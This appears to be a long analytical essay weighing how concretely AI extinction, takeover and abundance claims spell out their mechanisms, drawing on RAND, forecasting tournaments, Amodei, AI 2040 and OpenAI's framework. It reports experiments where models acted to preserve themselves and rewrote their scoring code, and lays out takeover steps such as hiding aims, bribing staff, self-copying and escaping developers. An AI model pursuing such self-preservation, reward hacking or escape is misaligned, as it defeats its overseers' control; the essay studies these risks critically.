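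They didn't think nuclear weapons could cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed, because people live in so many places. Similarly, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

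The team nevertheless judged engineered disease a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that the AI would have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, but the team thought that mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer told the public that extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to bring about. The full report is less reassuring, because it identifies a way somebody could make the Earth uninhabitable with greenhouse gases. In passages that The Sociable quotes, the team calls the gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in producing them.

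The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis too hard to refute. A plausible but unproved route to extinction doesn't refute it, and two of the three threats had plausible routes. Someone could have cited the same findings to support the opposite hypothesis, that no one could conclusively rule out extinction by AI.

The team also identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any method. It would have to acquire that aim, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people's help after society collapsed, because killing the survivors would take further work. This list is probably more useful than the verdicts on particular weapons, since it also applies to weapons that nobody has thought of.

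The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) replied that a superintelligence would not be limited to RAND's three methods, and that RAND should have started with how an AI could take control rather than with extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. Once an AI had control, it could kill people by any means and take as long as it wanted.

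The Observatory is right that taking control doesn't require killing everyone. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and an AI would need its own means of forcing a surrender. The Observatory suggests some, such as manipulating people through the media or hiring them with stolen money, but gives each only a sentence or so. When readers asked for a concrete example, the answer was that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in many genocides. That explains how an AI could kill people once it was in control, but not how it would gain control.

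### Five stories about who would do it

Critch and Tsimerman paid much more attention to motives than to weapons. They sorted their stories by who meant to kill, so their five categories cover every possible culprit but not every method. They note that saying humanity must prevent all five is a tautology.

The story about states has the clearest mechanism, because at every step someone has a reason to act as they do. Cheap robots make countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose from a war. Governments let fleets of drones defend their borders under fixed rules about when to strike back. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough, one violation triggers another, and calling off the drones would make them look weak.

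In the story about individuals, terrorists practise killing everyone in a simulated world until they "work out all the potential issues", and then do it in the real one. RAND's team was trying to identify those issues.

The story about AI itself is just as uneven in its detail. A whole paragraph describes how a social media AI, which wants more skills so that it can protect itself, bribes an impressionable employee of another company to steal the code of a more capable system. It even includes the robot that delivers the cash in a bag. The social media AI then asks the stolen system to take over the internet. The takeover is covered in part of a sentence, which says only that the system "complies with the request", and the two AIs then announce that they control many of the world's robots.

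These stories use drones to explain why people might let machines decide when to fight, but they don't explain what would happen to the last survivors, which RAND asked about. In the story about institutions, a company at war with governments releases a disease and "most humans die in the ensuing months", which would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

### Experiments on single steps

Neither RAND's team nor Critch and Tsimerman tested whether AI systems can do any of these things. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies that tried to. The reviewers began with published accounts, including Carlsmith's, of how an AI might seek power and escape its developers' control, and drew from them eight properties that would help it do so.

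Three of the reviewers then independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. They rated a study's evidence speculative if it had a serious failing on any of these questions, weak if it mostly called for caution, and strong if it mostly passed. The table shows their ratings, with the range they thought stricter or more lenient reviewers might reach. Some studies count more than once because they tested several properties.

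| Property | Findings for | Findings against | Judgement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
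| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
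| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They use "plausibility" to mean the strength and direction of the evidence, and they explicitly say that "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely". Scenario planners use "plausibility" differently, and an official could easily misread the phrase that way.

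Two of the experiments show why they were so cautious. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into crises in which a model could protect its goals only by doing something harmful. The models acted to preserve themselves, but they may only have been finding the one solution the scenario allowed. Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks with easy loopholes and found that some later rewrote the code that scored them. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. Nobody knows how often either behaviour would appear without such an artificial set-up.

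The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so its judgement on situational awareness may well be out of date. That judgement was also the most sensitive to how strictly people scored the studies. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight properties into a judgement about a whole takeover, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would work together. Two of the lead reviewers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. They point out that this makes it more notable that they found nothing stronger than weak support.

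They also think that nobody can responsibly get strong evidence about the most dangerous properties. For example, a researcher can't responsibly release an AI onto the internet to see whether it can copy itself and evade attempts to stop it. This partly answers Andreessen. Researchers can test many of the steps separately, but a realistic test of all of them together would risk causing the catastrophe. That is a good reason not to demand such a test, but the evidence remains weak without it.

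### What forecasters made of the missing mechanism

Before any of these studies came out, the Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters argue about mechanisms. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and the rest experts, including about 30 on AI. They worked in teams and could win prizes for good reasoning. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant questions the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

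| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.38% | 3% |

According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, the arguments centred on whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it had a plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe. People with low forecasts stressed how hard it would be to find everyone. One team thought an AI wouldn't hunt down remote villagers, just as it wouldn't exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither would threaten it. People with high forecasts listed possible weapons, or expected AI to invent technologies that nobody has considered.

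A survey after the tournament helps to separate the two arguments. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume that AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the technology would arrive. The remaining disagreement must be about what such an AI would want, what it could do and how people would respond, although the survey can't show how much of it was about mechanisms.

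The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about, among other things, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

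But the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the best questions the groups found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the worried group would worry less if it didn't. Uuk and colleagues found one study for this ability and one against it. The institute expected even a top question like this to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

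The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But people who did well on the questions with known answers were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly, so these results don't tell us whose long-term forecasts to trust.

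Recent panels gave very different answers for different outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was rapid, and 2% if it was slow. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, experts gave a 62% chance and superforecasters 70%. They most often expected it to happen through errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or through cyberattacks.

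Superforecasters are therefore at least as worried as the experts about AI harms when the harm is small enough and they can see how it would happen, so they are not generally complacent about AI. This fits the idea that their forecasts of extinction are lower because they can't see how it would happen. It doesn't prove it, because everyone thinks a disaster that kills 50 people is far more likely than extinction.

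Loose definitions make other figures hard to compare. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* summarizes a 2026 study in which a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Axios notes that not everyone who quotes a probability of "doom" means extinction.

### The nanotechnology dispute

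For years, the best-known answer to how an AI could kill everyone was nanotechnology. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* quotes a 2022 version from Yudkowsky, in which an AI persuades or bribes someone to help it make a microscopic factory, which then builds more advanced machines. Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model", meaning the least he would expect from a sufficiently powerful AI. The details therefore matter more than they do in the Sable story, because if even a very capable AI couldn't make the factory, Yudkowsky has overestimated the minimum such an AI could do, rather than just chosen a bad example.

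The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in 1986. He imagined machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything by placing each piece of matter precisely. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley replied that those machines work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing would eventually achieve.

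Bacteria show that microscopic things can physically copy themselves. It is still unclear whether anyone could build machines much tougher and more capable than bacteria, and whether an AI could design them without years of experiments. In 2023, titotal reviewed the research and found computer simulations of some of the parts but no working machine. Hadshar reports that some participants in the 2022 tournament similarly questioned whether proteins designed by an AI could do much more than existing ones, and how anyone would make enough of them.

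AI has replaced some experiments in a neighbouring field. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories used to spend months or years each working out. But it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has similar measurements for machines that don't exist. AlphaFold therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that a clever enough system can get a lot out of existing data, but not the further claim that it could do so with hardly any data.

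Scrutiny hasn't settled whether Yudkowsky's factory is possible, but it has narrowed a vague argument about superintelligence to the question of how far design can go without experiments, which researchers can study with today's systems. It has also made nanotechnology a poor example to give a sceptic, and some pessimists now argue instead that ordinary drones, hacking and disease would be enough. They think replacing the people who run the economy would be harder for an AI than killing them.

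Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, changed his mind because of routes like these. In 2023 he argued that language models weren't a threat to humanity, since all they could do was talk to people. By 2026 they were writing and running software, which he admits he should have foreseen, because code is a language too. He now worries most about a terrorist using AI to create diseases. He also thinks people could starve if AI wrote all the software in farm machinery and that software failed when too few programmers were left to repair it, though he expects another AI could probably fix it. His failure to think of these routes in 2023 was poor evidence that they didn't exist, because he had considered only what chatbots did then, not what else the underlying technology could do.

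### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that requires no secret plan, new weapon or sudden leap in AI's abilities. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, institutions have less reason to serve people, and voting or refusing to work gives people less influence.

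Losses in one area then make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and people who get most of their news and companionship from AI may be less inclined to object. Eventually people can't get their influence back, although nobody seized it. Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farmland is an extreme version of this process.

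For most of the steps, AI only has to be cheaper or better than a person, because competition then pushes organizations to use it. Governments funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they are often less responsive to their citizens than governments that depend on taxing them. People could also watch for early signs, such as a fall in the share of national income going to workers or in the share of government revenue coming from taxes on wages. AI has so far had no large effect on employment, so the process has hardly started, if it is going to happen at all.

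The hardest step to believe is that people would let it continue. The process would take years, and for much of that time people would still have votes and own the companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who holds back will lose to competitors who don't, and that people's means of objecting will weaken just as they need them most. This argument is convincing for a single company, which might go bankrupt if it refused to use AI. It is less convincing for a large democracy that can still pass laws and tax its richest companies, although competition between countries would make it reluctant to act alone.

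The outcome is also less definite than in a takeover that kills everyone, because people without influence might be starving or very comfortable. Smith, for example, thinks AI will eventually take charge of civilisation and hopes it will look after us, a future he finds sad but not terrifying. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on how much people value being in control. The review by Uuk and colleagues doesn't address this question, because it deliberately excluded cases in which people hand over decisions voluntarily.

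### What the accounts leave to the AI

The accounts are much more specific about some parts of a takeover than others.

| Step | What people have described or tested | What they leave to the AI's ability |
|---|---|---|
| It gets aims nobody intended and hides them. | Models deceive people in experiments, mostly in artificial settings. | Keeping the same aims for months while developers retrain and test it |
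| It escapes its developer's control. | It could bribe staff or copy itself to other computers, and studies of copying disagree. | Getting past good security and staying hidden |
| It gains power over governments and armies. | People may hand it important systems to save money or keep up with rivals. | Defeating those who refuse, including people with capable AIs of their own |
| It stops needing people. | It would have to run mines, chip factories, data centres and robot production. | Keeping all of these going without human workers |
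| It kills everyone. | RAND estimated what several weapons could do and who might survive. | Reaching the last survivors, or inventing something new |

The biggest gap in these scenarios is the middle step, in which a hidden program comes to overpower a government that is trying to stop it. Researchers have very little to say about how that would happen, though they can run experiments on deception and estimate how many people would survive a nuclear war. In his Scientific American article, Vermeer uses the word "somehow" four times when describing what an AI would have to do.

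*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a way to fill this gap. A takeover is easier to explain if companies and governments first give AI control of their power grids, factories and weapons for ordinary commercial and military reasons, because an AI with hidden aims could later exploit that control without having to seize it. This account depends more on people's carelessness than on the AI's brilliance, so a doubter can dispute it by looking at how companies and governments have handled other dangerous technologies.

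## Do claims of great benefit say how the benefit would come?

Promises of benefit also leave out steps, usually the ones between a capable AI and a healthy patient, and some include no steps at all. Doug Burgum's promise about cancer includes only a cause and an outcome, and Demis Hassabis's hope of curing all disease adds only a rough date.

Two longer accounts give much more detail, but about quite different things. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that AI could speed up medical research about tenfold. He explains how researchers would find cures but says little about who would have to decide what. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out, year by year, decisions that could lead governments safely to an age of plenty. Astral Codex Ten's summary of it covers the policing of computer chips at length, but its medical part is only "Various diseases get cured."

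### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that AI will give biology and medicine the next 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The 5–10 years begin once someone builds what he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and could work alone for weeks and direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He assumes, without arguing for it, that someone will build this soon, and asks what would follow.

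He doesn't think cures would follow at once, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, so he asks what a world with plenty of intelligence would run out of, and lists five limits.

| Limit | Example | How AI might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow, and animal experiments take months. | Run many experiments at once, and find laboratory methods that replace work on live animals. |
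| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from particle accelerators. | Help to build better instruments. |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead. | It mostly can't, though new tools can sometimes make the prediction unnecessary. |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. | Help to improve the trial system, or make the science good enough to need fewer trials. |
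| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light. | It can't. |

His case for a tenfold speed-up starts from the claim that most progress in biology comes from very few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give researchers a new way to measure or change living things. Examples are CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent would produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and because many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a million AI researchers could pursue many at once. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and he is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years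 of progress into one year.

This describes a mechanism, and a reader can question each part of it. CRISPR shows that people can overlook something important for decades, but one overlooked discovery can't show how many others remain. Amodei's guess that there are hundreds rests largely on his experience as a biologist.

Ten times as many discoveries could also produce less than ten times as much progress. He credits the big discoveries with more than half of all progress in biology. If they account for exactly half, and the other half doesn't speed up, biology would advance 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would take about nine years, which is just within his range, but a hundred would take about eighteen. He could answer that the rest mostly follows from the big discoveries and would speed up with them. That is plausible for laboratory work, but less so for testing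 drugs on people.

For particular diseases he relies more on trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and he infers that scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. The 95% reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress the trend. His case for doubling the human lifespan to 150 is weaker. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But as he concedes, that happened mostly because fewer children died, so it is very weak evidence about whether anyone can slow ageing.

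### The slow parts of biology

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty accepts most of this list of obstacles but thinks Amodei passes too quickly over the tools biologists would need to overcome them. He points out that biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, the microbe they have studied most, so they have to test it. Copying a gene and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal, because other proteins can do the work of a missing one. An AI would need much better measurements of living cells before it could predict results like these.

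McCarty suggests specific remedies, such as breeding faster-growing bacteria and, above all, making DNA more cheaply. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020. If it fell another hundredfold, laboratories could test many more of the proteins that scientists design on computers. If AI begins to speed up biology in the way Amodei describes, costs like this one should start falling again well before anyone prevents Alzheimer's, so observers can watch them for early evidence.

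Amodei would reply that he expects AI to invent better tools. He describes a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments and has robots or people carry them out, and he complains that people keep picturing a way to analyse data instead. But carrying out the experiments may stay slow. McCarty quotes a laboratory head, Sam Rodriques, whose team spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A very clever AI might have suspected the gasket sooner, but somebody would still have had to look in the dish and notice an oily film.

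Clinical trials are the obstacle critics raise most often. Amodei thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks they could approve drugs with large effects in about a year. The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because so many people were catching the virus that researchers soon saw whether vaccination prevented illness. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so even a perfect preventive drug would take years to test in healthy fifty-year-olds. Amodei sees the same difficulty with ageing and hopes for biological markers that would show early whether a treatment works. For the slowest diseases, his 5–10 year timeline depends on researchers finding such markers and regulators trusting them.

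The essay explains less about how the benefits would come as it moves away from medicine. Amodei is less confident that AI can make poor countries rich than that it can invent treatments, because AI would have to contend with corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust the treatments. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. He calls his suggestions for better courts and public services "somewhat vague ideas", and says that his section on work is short because he lacks clear answers. People who cite the essay as a forecast of general abundance are therefore relying on the parts Amodei was least sure about.

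### Two years on

Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagined 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, and cited METR's finding that one of his company's models could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. AI now clearly meets part of his definition of powerful AI, such as proving unsolved theorems. But the best model still fails at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the 5–10 years he allows for the cures have probably not begun. Even on his aggressive timetable, which starts in 2026, the cures would arrive between 2031 and 2036, so it is too early to call them late.

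The closest thing to an early test was Anthropic's DNA search in September 2026. The company said its agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the kind of discovery Amodei's argument depends on. But according to CNN, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations. If the agents found the system independently, the result supports Amodei's view that important discoveries can be found in existing data. It also supports McCarty, because the search took less than a day but weeks later nobody knew what the enzymes did.

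### Workers that build more workers

Promises of abundance depend on economic growth far faster than any country has managed, and the forecasts of such growth do include a mechanism. A company with enough money can always buy more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit. Owners would spend the income from their AI workers on the chips, power stations and robots needed for more AI workers.

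Suppose an AI worker and its equipment cost $50,000, and the worker earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owners reinvest everything, the workforce doubles every year and is about a thousand times larger after ten years. Some workers would do research that improves chips and AI, so the doublings could get faster. *AI 2040* relies on a process like this. In their summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that its AI population doubles once or twice a year and its economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33.

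The main objection is that the thousandth AI worker wouldn't earn as much as the first. If some necessary part of the work doesn't speed up, it becomes a bottleneck, and more AI labour adds little. Suppose AI does 80% of all work 100 times as fast as people do now. People still do the other 20% at the old speed, and everyone who loses a job to AI moves into that 20%. Something that used to take 100 hours of work now takes

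80 ÷ 100 + 20 = 20.8 hours

so the economy can produce 100 ÷ 20.8 = 4.8 times as much. If the change takes ten years, that is growth of about 17% a year. An infinitely fast AI would only raise the 4.8 to 5. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Work that AI can't speed up | Output if AI does the rest 100 times as fast | Yearly growth over ten years | Output if AI is infinitely fast |
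|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 7% | 2 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 17% | 5 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 33% | 20 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 48% | 100 times |

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* quoted a footnote in which, once an obvious misprint is corrected, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. In this simple model, the economy can grow that much only if less than 0.5% of all work stays at human speed.

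The model is too strict in assuming that people always need the same mixture of things. They could buy far more of whatever AI makes cheaply, and AI might learn the remaining tasks or find ways to do without them, as Amodei expects in biology. But the model also assumes that extra people can always help with the remaining tasks, which is too generous. Hiring more staff doesn't make cells divide faster, for example. The two sides mostly disagree about which parts of the economy would stay slow and for how long, and researchers could study this question industry by industry.

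So far the measured effects are small. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money went on imports, and he called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The 0.3% comes from spending on AI, not from work done by AI, so even a much larger figure wouldn't show that AI workers were producing more AI workers. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but there is very little evidence that it is speeding up the construction of factories and power stations. *AI 2040* puts its extreme growth in the 2030s, so Furman's figures neither refute nor support it.

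### A recommended future

*AI 2040* sets out a series of decisions by particular governments, which Amodei's essay mostly lacks. In the late 2020s the United States and China agree to stop AI from improving itself at a runaway pace. They take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace the existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of the chips, and thinks a country would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI in secret with the rest. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that it might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

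The agreement doesn't require America and China to trust each other. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes America putting almost all its data centres in Mongolia and China putting its own in Canada, within reach of the rival country, so that if either country cheats, the other can destroy its computers. The chips also stop working unless the rival government keeps sending them an encrypted message to continue.

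The two countries then let AI improve gradually, and pause in the mid-2030s when it is about as capable as the best human experts. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, while governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year. The dividend may be compatible with the cap, because the scenario ties the payment to computing power and adjusts the dollars for steep falls in prices. But $1.6 million gives a reader little idea of what a family could buy.

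Why anyone would keep paying the dividend matters more. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to pay it. Kokotajlo's answer, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, is that by then many companies in many countries would have equally good AI and would have to be open about how they trained it, so no company could use its AI to manipulate elections. This causal detail is useful because anyone who doubts the dividend can look for weaknesses in it.

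The scenario's biggest assumption is that American politics produces only good choices, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The authors stipulate this, which exempts America from the group's own rule that people in a story should act in their own interest. The exemption is legitimate in advice to the American government, but it means the scenario can't be used as evidence that the benefits are coming. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan.

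Semafor's reviewer thought the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The newsletter Faster, Please! went too far in arguing that one plainly absurd premise is reason enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd. If no American president would ever sign the agreement, nobody will receive the dividend this way, but the method of monitoring data centres could still work, and governments could use it in a more modest treaty.

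Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more precisely that China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, and that Beijing would see an agreement that preserved America's lead as containment. The scenario's answer is that several frightening episodes convince American leaders that they can't control AI while racing China. Whether that would be enough to make them give up their lead is a political judgement, which more detail about chips won't help to settle.

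Forethought, a research group sympathetic to the plan, thinks the plan could make a failure much worse because the world keeps adding computers while the agreement holds. There would be about 100 times as many by 2033, and 100 times that by 2040. The scenario estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. A process that would once have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

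Forethought also doubts that either country would carry out its threat. If America cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from firing nuclear weapons first would here stop it from enforcing the treaty. Forethought leans towards limiting the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly, although it isn't sure that this is safer. Critics could find this flaw and suggest a repair only because the proposal explained how the threat was supposed to work.

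### If institutions set the pace

Both accounts assume that once AI is capable enough, organisations will make use of it within a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of progress in AI's abilities does. They class Amodei's compressed century as "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. This is a little unfair, since Amodei lists five bottlenecks himself, but he does expect that intelligence increasingly "routes around" them.

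Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives a fuller version, which separates the invention of a technology from its use in products and from the spread of those products. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates this with law firms. A better language model is an invention, someone then has to build a legal research tool with it, and persuading most firms to adopt the tool takes longer still. There are good reasons for some of the delay. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals with that experience will want to test the next tool themselves.

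This account also gives a mechanism, which explains why good technology can take a long time to help anyone. American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to reorganise their work around it. But knowing the stages doesn't tell anyone how long each will last. Whether AI transformed medicine in eight years or forty, a supporter could say afterwards that institutions had set the pace. The account also needs to explain why competition wouldn't force slow organisations to change or go out of business, as Kulveit and colleagues expect it to.

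Its supporters have sometimes been more definite. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written with people from the other side of the debate, Kapoor (2025) expects AI to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029, while having an economic effect comparable to the internet's. Events could prove this wrong. The small gains that Furman found don't yet favour either view, because Kapoor and colleagues would predict them for 2026, and so would most people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s.

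Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat the bottlenecks as fixed, and they think institutions need serious reform. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, describes how they apply this to medicine. AI may find drugs faster while trials still take years, so they would ask whether the trials could be redesigned. They have founded a non-profit, STABL, to collect evidence about such bottlenecks and how quickly people adopt AI. If its researchers could measure what share of the time between a discovery and a treated patient goes on steps that AI can't shorten, anyone could put that share into the calculation above and see how much of Amodei's speed-up would be left.

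## How much detail do risk assessors, regulators and AI companies require?

Kapoor and colleagues want to measure the slow steps between a discovery and a cure. People who have to guard against harm from AI already break that harm into steps, and some have written down what a scenario must contain before they will act on it. They can't wait for forecasters to agree, because insurers have to set prices and AI companies have to decide whether to release their next models.

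### OpenAI's causal pathway

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for in its models. The company tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm. |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests of the ability that closely track the potential for that harm. |
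| Severe | The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right. |

Under OpenAI's first criterion, "it must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". One pathway is enough, and OpenAI doesn't ask how probable it is. This criterion alone requires about as much detail as a possibility account must provide. The second criterion requires considerably more, because OpenAI can't test for an ability until it knows which ability the pathway depends on. A tester could check whether "the AI finds unknown flaws in well-protected software without help", but "the AI outwits its monitors" is too vague to test.

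Three kinds of ability meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For biological and chemical abilities, the pathway to harm is easy to follow. A model enables someone with basic scientific training to make a known weapon, so more people can attempt an attack. For self-improvement, OpenAI describes a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If nobody can predict the consequences, the pathway does not extend to the harm itself. OpenAI is probably right to track self-improvement anyway, since it could make the other dangers arrive sooner, but doing so clearly relaxes the company's own first criterion.

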